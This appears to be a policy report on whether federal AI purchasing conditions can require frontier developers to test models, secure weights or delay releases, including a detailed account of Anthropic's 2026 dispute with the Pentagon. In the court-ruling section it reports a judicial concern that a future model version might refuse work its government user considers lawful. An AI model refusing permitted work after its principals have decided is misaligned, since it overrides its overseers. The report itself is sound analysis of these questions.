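Agencies buy most AI as a commercial product under Part 12 of the FAR, where they should generally use the same terms as other customers. An agency that wants a term inconsistent with customary practice needs a statute or an approved waiver, as Tillipman (2026) explains in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*.

Tillipman was writing about a clause GSA proposed in March 2026 that covered, among other things, data ownership, foreign components, testing and the vendor's own usage policies. Tillipman supports terms that let the government inspect a product, limit what the vendor does with government data and avoid lock-in, but objects to terms that dictate how the vendor builds and runs the product. This distinction is a good guide to which terms a commercial seller will call abnormal, though it is not a legal test.

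In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue that Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation is badly suited to compelling disclosure of training data, model weights or audit logs. OMB memoranda don't solve this problem because they bind agencies, and apply to a contractor only when an agency writes them into a contract. Goodwin and Salem propose that agencies buy AI for consequential decisions under Part 15, which allows more tailored negotiation but takes longer.

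Industry custom also changes. The White House accord makes it harder for the companies that signed it to argue that safety testing is not normal practice in their industry, but they could still argue that no ordinary customer gets to supervise the testing.

### Testing the model that the agency buys

An agency has a strong legal basis for requiring a developer to test the model on offer and hand over the results. The Kahn majority read "economy and efficiency" to cover quality and suitability. The agency hardly needs the Procurement Act, because its ordinary authority to buy a product includes specifying what it buys, so the condition should survive even in circuits that reject the nexus test. Tillipman, who criticizes much of GSA's draft, thinks the government "should absolutely test what it purchases".

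A bidder's best objection would be that a test goes beyond what the agency needs. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, an agency may restrict competition only as far as its needs require, unless another law authorizes more. Testing whether a model leaks confidential files plainly serves the agency, but testing whether it helps someone make a biological weapon mainly protects the public. A bidder could say that the second test is irrelevant to a model bought to draft letters. The agency could reply that its own staff or an intruder might misuse the model. That reply is reasonable for any general-purpose system and stronger for a health or security agency, but the bidder might well win if the tool only transcribes meetings.

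The agency should also publish its criteria and give the developer a chance to fix a fault. Tillipman criticises GSA's draft for letting officials base consequential decisions on assessments whose methods they need not disclose.

### Testing every model before any release

A condition requiring the developer to test all its models before release would be contestable. The government would rely on Kahn to argue that a model released to consumers today may become part of a federal service next year. It could add that a problem with one model can interrupt supply to everyone, as happened with Fable 5 in June.

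The argument's weakness is its link to savings. Carter's limits held down prices that the government itself paid, whereas most of the benefit of testing a consumer model goes to people outside government. As with vaccination, the government claims that a broad public protection will also make its contractors more reliable. In the Ninth Circuit, if Nebraska v. Su still stands, the President would need a clearer source of power than the Act's statement of purpose. A court might also see the condition as regulation because it would apply across all AI purchases, but under Reich that would not defeat the condition unless it conflicted with a statute.

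The answer depends largely on whether the developer needs permission to release a model. A developer that must only test and report remains free to release it. The "greenlight" that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would work more like a licence. Developers could argue that publishing a model's code or weights is speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official approval before publication.

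The government could cite Kahn, in which unions argued that Carter's programme was mandatory in practice. The D.C. Circuit replied that nobody has a right to a government contract and that unwilling companies need not sell to the government. But the court was interpreting a law on wage and price controls, so its answer would not settle a free speech claim.

### Securing model weights across the company

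Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. A contract clause could require the developer to protect the weights of every model it holds, including unreleased ones.

A clause requiring the developer to protect the weights from theft is easy to defend for the model that the agency uses. A foreign intelligence service with a copy could search it for weaknesses and then attack the government's version. The clause can cover the weights wherever the developer keeps them, because a copy stolen from a research server is the same model as one stolen from a government server.

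Contract conditions on models that the government does not buy are harder to justify. The best argument for them is that these models often share a network and staff accounts with the government's model, so an intruder who gets in through a research project may reach the government's model too. A partial precedent is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a Pentagon scheme that sets security requirements for contractors. But Tillipman describes it as applying to contracts that involve federal contract information or controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material that the government has not classified. A developer's weights are its own property and may contain neither kind of information.

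A company-wide clause is therefore open to challenge, though it is more likely to survive than a requirement for universal testing before release. An agency could make the clause easier to defend by limiting it to systems that store the delivered model or give access to it. The clause would then cover much of a typical developer's infrastructure without claiming control over the whole company, but it would not cover a model on a fully separate network.

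### What survives a new president

A President can revoke an executive order in a day. Trump revoked Biden's wage order on March 14, 2025, and within ten days news reports said that the Labor Department had stopped enforcing it. Signed contracts may still contain the old clause, but the contractor owes that duty to the government, which can choose not to enforce it. Other orders last much longer, such as the 1965 order on affirmative action by contractors, which survived for almost sixty years before Trump revoked it.

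Of the three AI conditions, testing of the purchased model is the most likely to last, because individual agencies can keep asking for it without a presidential order. To stop them, a new President would have to forbid it. Universal testing before release is the least likely to last, because it would probably depend on a government-wide order and gives individual buyers little that they need for their own work.

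A weight-security requirement could last if officials moved it into acquisition rules. CMMC grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive information and now has its own clause in the defence supplement to the FAR. Tillipman cites CMMC and FedRAMP as evidence that federal risk frameworks outlast the administrations that create them. But both are examples that lasted, and the vaccine and wage conditions did not. Agencies kept needing secure suppliers whichever party held office, and they would probably have the same continuing need for weight security.

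After the vaccine and wage conditions were revoked, courts vacated the Ninth Circuit's vaccine ruling and the Fifth Circuit's wage ruling, both of which had favoured presidential power. A President who imposed an AI condition now could therefore cite fewer favourable precedents than Biden's lawyers won.

Congress could avoid the economy-and-efficiency problem by enacting the condition itself. If a statute required agencies to buy only from developers that test every model, nobody would need to show that the tests saved money. The statute would also override the preference for customary commercial terms, and a later President could not revoke it by order. Free-speech limits would still apply, since Congress had also enacted the condition that the Supreme Court struck down in 2013.

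But passing a statute would be slower. A short amendment to the Procurement Act could authorize the President to set AI testing and security conditions for contractors and leave the technical details to agencies. It might be easier to draft than a full regulatory law, but it would still need a majority in both chambers.

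## How much bargaining power does federal AI spending give?

Even a lawful purchasing condition has no effect if the developer would rather lose the sale than accept it. The largest frontier developers now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so a typical federal contract is a tiny share of their revenue. Most of the government's bargaining power comes from what a contract offers besides money, such as access to classified work, and from powers that don't depend on buying anything.

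### What the federal government spends on AI

Published totals for federal AI spending run from under $1 billion to more than $13 billion, mainly because some count obligations, which are money agencies have legally committed to pay, and others count contract ceilings, which are the most agencies may order. An agency can order far less than the ceiling.

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from $355 million to about $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023. Obligations, the money agencies had committed to spend, rose only from $261 million to $675 million, which left them at about 15% of the potential value. Some of these contracts were new, so agencies had not had time to order much, but the gap is a good reason to distrust headlines that quote potential value.

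The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request of $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems is a broader total. Most of it is for uncrewed vehicles, so a company that sells a language model competes for very little of that money. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) puts federal AI research and development at $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026, down from an estimated $2.3 billion the year before. That money pays for things like datasets, testbeds and training resources, so it is a poor guide to what agencies buy.

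An older estimate from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which put federal AI spending at over $2 billion for fiscal 2022, is still cited. That fiscal year ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the estimate covers a period when agencies bought almost nothing from today's frontier developers.

None of these totals isolates what agencies pay for frontier models. Individual contracts are a better starting point.

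### One contract as a share of revenue

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's was to run for two years. A contract on those terms would bring in at most $100 million a year, or about $15 million a year at the ratio Brookings found.

Anthropic's revenue is the easiest to establish, because the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.95 billion, which is $67.8 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, was about $50 billion in September, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

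Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. Its cloud division, which sells AI models to organisations, was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $70 billion by the end of that year. The figure for xAI is much older. Bloomberg reported revenue of $107 million for the third quarter of 2025, a few months before the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI.

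| Developer | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $67.8 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion (September 2026, annualized) | 0.2% |
| Alphabet | More than $400 billion (2025) | Under 0.03% |
| Google Cloud alone | Over $70 billion (rate at the end of 2025) | About 0.14% |
| xAI | $0.43 billion (third quarter of 2025, times four) | 23% |

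The first two rows are not quite comparable because Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills found that OpenAI's revenue would be about $70 billion under Anthropic's method, which would lower OpenAI's share in the table to 0.14%.

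For xAI the share is large, but the figure is more than a year old and xAI is no longer a standalone company. The figure still illustrates a small developer's position. A contract that would make little difference to Anthropic could decide whether a young company meets its annual sales target.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose by 1,127% in a year, which implies about $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. At that earlier rate, the Pentagon contract's $100 million a year was 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue. That share has fallen by more than 90% since the Pentagon signed the contract.

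Anthropic estimates that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), which draws on a prospectus that Reuters saw before the public filing. That limit still leaves room for substantial government business, since 1% of Anthropic's current annual rate is $678 million, far more than one Pentagon contract. The figure may also leave out agencies that use Claude, Anthropic's model, through a cloud company or a contractor. The share might have been higher if President Trump had not told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology.

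Federal agencies would have to pay Anthropic about $6.8 billion a year for their contracts to equal a tenth of its present revenue. That is ten times what Brookings found agencies had committed to all AI contracts in 2023.

### When it pays to accept a condition

A developer that cares only about money should accept a condition when

F + I > C

where F is the profit on its federal sales, I is the value of everything else those sales bring, and C is the cost of complying. C includes only the extra cost. A developer that already runs a test for its own purposes spends nothing more on the test itself when an agency asks for the results.

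F is profit, not revenue, because a developer that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving it. Suppose that half of each extra dollar of sales remains after that cost. This is possible even though Anthropic made a net loss in the third quarter (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026), because most of what it spends on training new models would be the same with or without federal customers. A contract that brings in $100 million a year would then be worth $50 million a year in profit.

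Now suppose an agency wants a report on whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The developer already tests for this, but would have to hire an outside evaluator, write up the results and answer questions, at a cost of $5 million a year. It should accept, since it gains $50 million and spends $5 million. It would still break even on sales of $10 million a year. Below that, it would need some indirect benefit to make the report worthwhile, so the difference between a ceiling and actual orders matters even for a cheap condition.

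Suppose instead the agency will buy only from developers that withhold each major model from all customers for 30 days while officials examine it. The most Anthropic could earn from the Pentagon contract in a year equals roughly 13 hours of its sales, which averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter.

A delay would stop only some of those sales. Customers could keep using the older model, but some would switch to a competitor and others would put off new projects. Losing 5% of its sales for 30 days would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about $276 million and its profit by $138 million. The contract is worth $50 million, so Anthropic should refuse it unless the indirect benefits are worth at least $88 million. If two major releases a year were delayed, those benefits would have to reach $226 million.

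The 5% is a guess, and the decision depends heavily on it. The break-even point for one release a year is a loss of 1.8% of the month's sales. A developer might stay below that if officials examined the model during the developer's own safety tests, because the review would then add little delay. It might lose far more than 5% if a competitor released a better model during the delay and customers never came back.

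How much a developer loses by accepting a delay also depends on what its competitors do. If every leading developer accepted the same delay, each would lose much less, because customers would have no better product to switch to. If one refused, it could win customers from the rest. A developer might therefore accept a condition only if it expects its competitors to accept it too. A law removes that uncertainty for the companies it covers, but a purchasing condition does so only if all the serious competitors want to sell to the government.

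A developer would find a narrower delay much easier to accept. If the agency asked only that its own copy arrive 30 days late, the developer could release the model to everyone else on schedule and lose almost nothing. But this product-level condition would protect only the agency. Protecting the public would require delaying the release to everyone, which would be expensive for the developer.

For a small developer, a federal contract can be worth more than the sales lost to a delay. At its 2025 rate, xAI took in about $36 million a month, so a contract paying $100 million a year would have been worth more than all of its sales during a 30-day delay. Spending therefore gives the government the most influence over companies with few private customers and the least over those whose models are in highest private demand. The companies in highest demand probably include the developers of the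 most capable models, which are the main reason for wanting safety conditions.

### The one-dollar deals

Developers have shown that they value federal business for more than the revenue. In August and September 2025, GSA announced deals at nominal prices. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year. Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency through 2026, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months.

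These companies gave up money to get their products into government offices. Suppose one deal covered 200,000 employees and serving each of them cost $5 a month. The developer would spend $12 million a year and be paid almost nothing, so it must have expected other benefits worth at least that much.

Much of that expected benefit was probably future revenue. Staff get used to a tool, the agency builds it into its work, and the developer charges a normal price when the offer ends. GSA plans a similar change for USAi, which it launched as a free service. By May 2026 the platform had 15 pilot agencies and a waiting list. According to GovWin, GSA's budget documents show that it will start charging agencies in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

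When an agency pays only $1 for an AI tool, its bargaining power comes from the prospect of a paid renewal, since cancelling the contract would take almost no revenue from the developer. That prospect is worth most just before the offer ends, so that is a good time to ask for a safety condition. By then, however, the agency's staff may depend on the tool, and the developer will know it.

### Classified work

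A competitor can match a discount more easily than it can gain access to classified networks. A developer needs approved computing facilities and staff with security clearances, and once it has them, it is well placed to win later work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

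Having eight suppliers helps the Pentagon negotiate, because it can do without any one of them. GovWin points out that the arrangement prevents "vendor lock-in", in which a customer cannot easily leave a supplier. But it also divides the work among more companies, so each has less to lose by leaving. The Pentagon's position is strongest if the suppliers are close substitutes. If one company's model is far better at an important task, the other seven agreements give the Pentagon little leverage over that company.

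The $100 million example does not show what this work is worth to a developer. Classified orders may be much larger than public ones, and the developer may learn from users whose problems it would never otherwise see. Some employees and investors will see the work as a benefit, while others will object to it. Outsiders cannot put a dollar value on any of this, and developers may not be able to either.

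### Sales through other companies

Some of the government's influence reaches developers through companies that sell their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). All three also have large federal businesses, and together with Oracle they share a Pentagon cloud contract capped at $9 billion. If the Pentagon required its cloud suppliers to offer only models that had passed a particular test, Anthropic would have a reason to take the test even without a federal contract of its own.

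How well this works depends on whether the reseller would lose more by giving up federal sales or by dropping the model. A defence contractor that earns most of its income from the Pentagon would drop an untested model at once, but a cloud company would hesitate. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to Rijo, so these companies have a large stake in its success and good reason to lobby against a condition that threatened it. Unless the condition covered their whole business, they could also offer the tested model on their government service and keep selling the untested one to everyone else.

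The government can put more pressure on an AI company by designating it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation can shut the company out of subcontracts as well as contracts. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 in a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, and the company is challenging the designation in court.

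### Reputation with private customers

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence of how a dispute with the government might affect private sales. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contract protections. The company also wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the government's actions, as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

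Even a small effect of this kind would matter more than the contract. If 1% of Anthropic's revenue depended on good relations with the government, that would be $678 million a year, nearly seven times the most the Pentagon contract could pay. In the example of the delayed release, Anthropic needed $88 million in indirect profit to justify accepting, which it would get if good relations protected 0.26% of its sales.

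The effect may not be large. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over one they left out. Anthropic's sales have also grown very fast during the dispute, with $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and more than that in the third quarter alone. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

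The warnings also concern much harsher treatment than the loss of a contract. Anthropic faced a presidential order to agencies, a finding that it endangered national security and, in June, export controls on two of its models. A bank might well hesitate to buy from a company in that position, but it would have little reason to care that a developer had declined to bid for a contract over its testing terms. A purchasing condition puts this extra pressure on developers only if private buyers treat a refusal as a sign that something is wrong with the product, or if the government punishes the refusal.

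### The government as more than a customer

The 19-day block on Fable 5 shows that the government can cost Anthropic more by blocking a model than by withdrawing its own business. Anthropic's total sales averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of the year, or about $1.7 billion over 19 days. The actual loss must have been smaller, because customers could use Anthropic's other models. But even a tenth of that amount, about $170 million, would exceed the most the Pentagon contract could pay in a year.

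An analyst cited in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) thought that rival developers might fear losing billions to a similar export-control order. The government also decides which chips companies may export, investigates mergers and can demand information from industry. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

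For SpaceX, the owner of xAI, the government is a far more important customer. SpaceX describes strong relationships with US agencies as critical to its business in its filing, according to Deccan Chronicle. An official negotiating over Grok would therefore have much more influence than its price alone would give, because SpaceX would not want to risk its launch contracts.

All this makes developers more likely to accept a condition, but it is weak support for the purchasing route. If a company agrees to a test because it fears an export order, the threat secured the agreement and the contract only records it. The threat would work just as well on a company that sold nothing to the government. Such a threat is also less predictable than a contract term, since a developer can read a solicitation and decide whether to bid, but cannot know in advance what will provoke an official.

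### Whether the indirect leverage will last

Adding up the indirect benefits can make the government's position look strong, but almost none of them can be reliably valued in dollars. Advocates and sceptics can therefore each choose figures that support their own view of whether a given condition is worth accepting. The revenue share is too narrow a measure, but people can at least check it.

These benefits may also matter less as developers' private revenue grows. OpenAI expects its revenue to reach an annual rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). Unlike the earlier $70 billion figure, this one reflects expected growth. A federal customer may help a young company persuade its first bank or hospital to buy, but it helps a company that already serves thousands of them much less.

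As a developer grows, a federal contract of fixed size will still justify cheap conditions but may not justify expensive ones. A test report costs about the same whether a developer earns $5 billion a year or $50 billion, while the cost of a delayed release rises with sales. At its revenue a year earlier, Anthropic would have lost about $11 million in profit from the delay in the example, and the $50 million contract would easily have justified it. At its present revenue, the contract covers little more than a third of the cost.

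Reputation is the one indirect benefit that could grow as fast as the sales lost by waiting, because both are shares of private sales. A very large developer deciding whether to delay a release would therefore compare the share of its sales that it would lose by waiting with the share it would lose by falling out with the government, and the size of the contract would hardly matter. Federal purchases could grow too, especially when the nominal prices end, but agencies would have to pay Anthropic about twelve times as much to restore the weight that a Pentagon contract had for the company in 2025.

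## Would frontier developers accept conditions or give up federal business?

Nearly all the leading American developers sell to the government, or want to, so a purchasing condition could reach them, but not the Chinese companies a few months behind them or a laboratory that sells nothing. It is harder to predict whether the American developers would keep selling to the government if the terms became demanding. Anthropic lost Pentagon business in 2026 for refusing a contract term that would have loosened its safety limits, whereas a safety condition would add to them.

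### Who sells to the government

| Route to the US government | Developers | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales, including classified work | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Reflection | OpenAI and Google are at the frontier; the others trail them |
| Civilian agencies, but not the Pentagon | Anthropic | At the frontier |
| Mainly through contractors and free downloads | Meta | Behind the three leaders |
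| No sales | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba | A few months behind |
| No sales | Safe Superintelligence | Hard to judge from outside |

The first row lists the companies that signed the Pentagon's classified-network agreements in May 2026, except Oracle, which supplies computing rather than frontier models. xAI is included through its owner, SpaceX. Reflection is a start-up that builds open-weight models.

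Some developers supply agencies mostly through other companies. In November 2024 Meta made its Llama models available to national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and in September 2025 GSA cleared them for civilian agencies. Because anyone could download Llama for free, GSA had no price to negotiate and little to withhold from Meta. An agency could still apply a condition to Meta through a contractor that wanted to build on its models, but Meta would lose hardly any revenue if that contractor chose another model.

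The Chinese developers have no federal sales to lose. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. An agency can forbid its contractors to use Kimi, but that gives Moonshot no reason to test the model. An American statute would also be hard to enforce, since Moonshot trains its models in China and has already published the weights.

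Safe Superintelligence is a better example of a company that the government could regulate by law but not through contracts. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 and announced that it would release no product before a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan doesn't need customers, federal or otherwise.

The objection that conditions bind only willing sellers is therefore weak for the three companies with the strongest public models. It would become much stronger if one of them decided to give up federal business.

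### The term that Anthropic refused

The best account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It was a prototype agreement of a kind that falls outside the FAR, as *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains, so the two sides had to negotiate many protections that an ordinary federal contract includes by default.

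Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a term allowing "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 a strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made similar wording standard for its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered more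 than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin wrote in the order that these threats were contradictory, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

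Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on March 3, under two statutes. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

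Agencies had already begun cutting ties with Anthropic. GSA removed its models from USAi on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had cut off access by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and to remove it as a subcontractor.

### OpenAI's rival agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, negotiated in a few days, within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

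OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. Tillipman thinks the important difference from Anthropic's position is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. Under OpenAI's wording, the Pentagon initially decides what the law permits, and a contractor that disagrees can usually do little until afterwards.

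Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. On March 2 Altman announced amendments. One rules out "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

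Tillipman doubts that the amendment does much. The word "intentionally" could exempt a search that sweeps up Americans' data as a by-product, and the clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so its effect depends on how the Pentagon reads those laws. OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. It runs the models in its own cloud, where it can monitor use and block requests. But Hegseth's memo also favoured models without usage limits, so it is unclear what happens if OpenAI's software blocks something the contract allows.

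OpenAI nevertheless got better terms a few days after signing, because its users and staff objected in public. Few defence contractors have that kind of bargaining power.

The May 2026 agreements then gave the Pentagon eight suppliers for its classified networks, none of them Anthropic. Hegseth's memo applied to all the Pentagon's AI contracts, so these companies presumably accepted the term that Anthropic had refused. Altman had predicted to employees that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would "effectively" offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

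### What the courts blocked

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and a different court reviews each. One court blocked the designation and the other upheld it, so reports of either outcome are right.

| Government action | Rulings | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin enjoined agencies from carrying it out on March 26, and ruled for Anthropic on August 27 | Not in effect |
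| Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin enjoined it on March 26 and found it unlawful on August 27 | Not in effect |
| Designation under a defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Lin enjoined it on March 26 and set it aside on August 27 | Not in effect |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | D.C. Circuit declined to pause it on April 8 and upheld it on September 25 | In effect |

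Lin's March order came 27 days after Trump's post. It restored the situation that existed before February 27, but the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still lawfully change suppliers. In August she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a hearing before punishing it. She ruled against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including GSA, Treasury and Homeland Security. Five other agencies, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, won on one claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision to drop Anthropic.

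The statute before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version, but Lin found no evidence that it would.

The 2018 law is broader, and the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the risk need not involve a bad motive. The Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a new version would refuse work it considered lawful. The majority also mentioned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's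 use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding.

The courts also disagreed about the cause of the exclusion. Lin thought that Anthropic's public criticism had provoked it. The D.C. Circuit majority attributed it to the company's refusal to accept "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", and so found no violation of free speech. But neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy from somebody else if Anthropic rejected its terms. An agency would have the same right if a developer rejected a safety condition.

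Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13 when it asked the full court to rehear the case, contending that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse based this prediction on the full court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

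### Sales and federal use after the ban

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon had already announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

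The change was slower than Hegseth's language suggested. Tillipman cites reports that the military kept using Claude in its Iran operations, where the model proposed targets through software from the contractor Palantir. Officials reportedly planned to use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before they had a replacement.

Elsewhere in government, interest in Anthropic recovered within weeks. The company briefed officials on its Mythos model before announcing it in April. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA and NASA were starting to use it, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while another was removing the company's models.

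The effect on revenue is harder to establish. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Lin's order cites Anthropic's forecast that, if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue overall. The losses already on record were smaller. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

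Amodei (2026) had been calmer on March 5, when the company's priority was to reassure customers. He wrote that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them because it covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic's revenue growth since then suggests that he was right about most customers. But Lin's injunction suspended the harshest measures after less than a month, so the growth does not show that a frontier developer could survive all of them so easily.

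### Refusing to loosen limits and refusing to tighten them

Anthropic's refusal shows that at least one frontier developer will risk a federal contract over a principle. The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, but Amodei knew when he refused that Hegseth had threatened much worse than cancelling it.

But Anthropic wanted to remain a government supplier while refusing to supply two things. It was willing to keep serving the Pentagon on the old terms, was still exchanging drafts on March 4, and sued to keep its other federal business. It also gave agencies access to Mythos during the litigation.

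A safety condition would probably raise different objections from a developer. Suppose the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to have an outside evaluator test Claude for biological weapons risks. Anthropic already tests for them, and it was founded to develop AI safely, so its objections would probably have concerned cost, confidentiality or the choice of evaluator. It has accepted similar duties before, including CAISI's testing and the commitments it made to get Fable 5 back on the market. It made those commitments under an export order, so they are poor evidence of what it would accept freely.

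The public reaction would differ as well. Anthropic's refusal won it new users and the support of its competitors' employees. A developer that gave up a contract rather than test for biological weapons risks would have to defend that choice to its own staff, and its customers might wonder what the test would have found. Anthropic's case therefore probably makes developers seem more likely to refuse an undemanding testing or reporting condition than they are.

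Anthropic's case is a poor guide to how developers would respond to expensive conditions. A developer asked to delay every major release might refuse simply because the delays would lose it sales. A company that cared little about safety might refuse sooner than Anthropic. There is no public example of a frontier developer facing that choice in a federal contract.

The Pentagon also had substitutes. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI signed within days. An agency imposing a safety condition would also have substitutes if most developers accepted it, but if the two best developers refused, the agency would have to use a weaker model or drop the condition.

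The threat of designation could make refusal riskier for every developer. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer may conclude that rejecting any term an agency calls essential could get it excluded from the whole defence supply chain. The ruling does not quite go that far, because the law still requires a risk that someone will manipulate the product. Refusing to let officials inspect the security of model weights might support a finding of that risk, but it would be much harder to base one on a refusal to delay a consumer release.

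### Google and Project Maven

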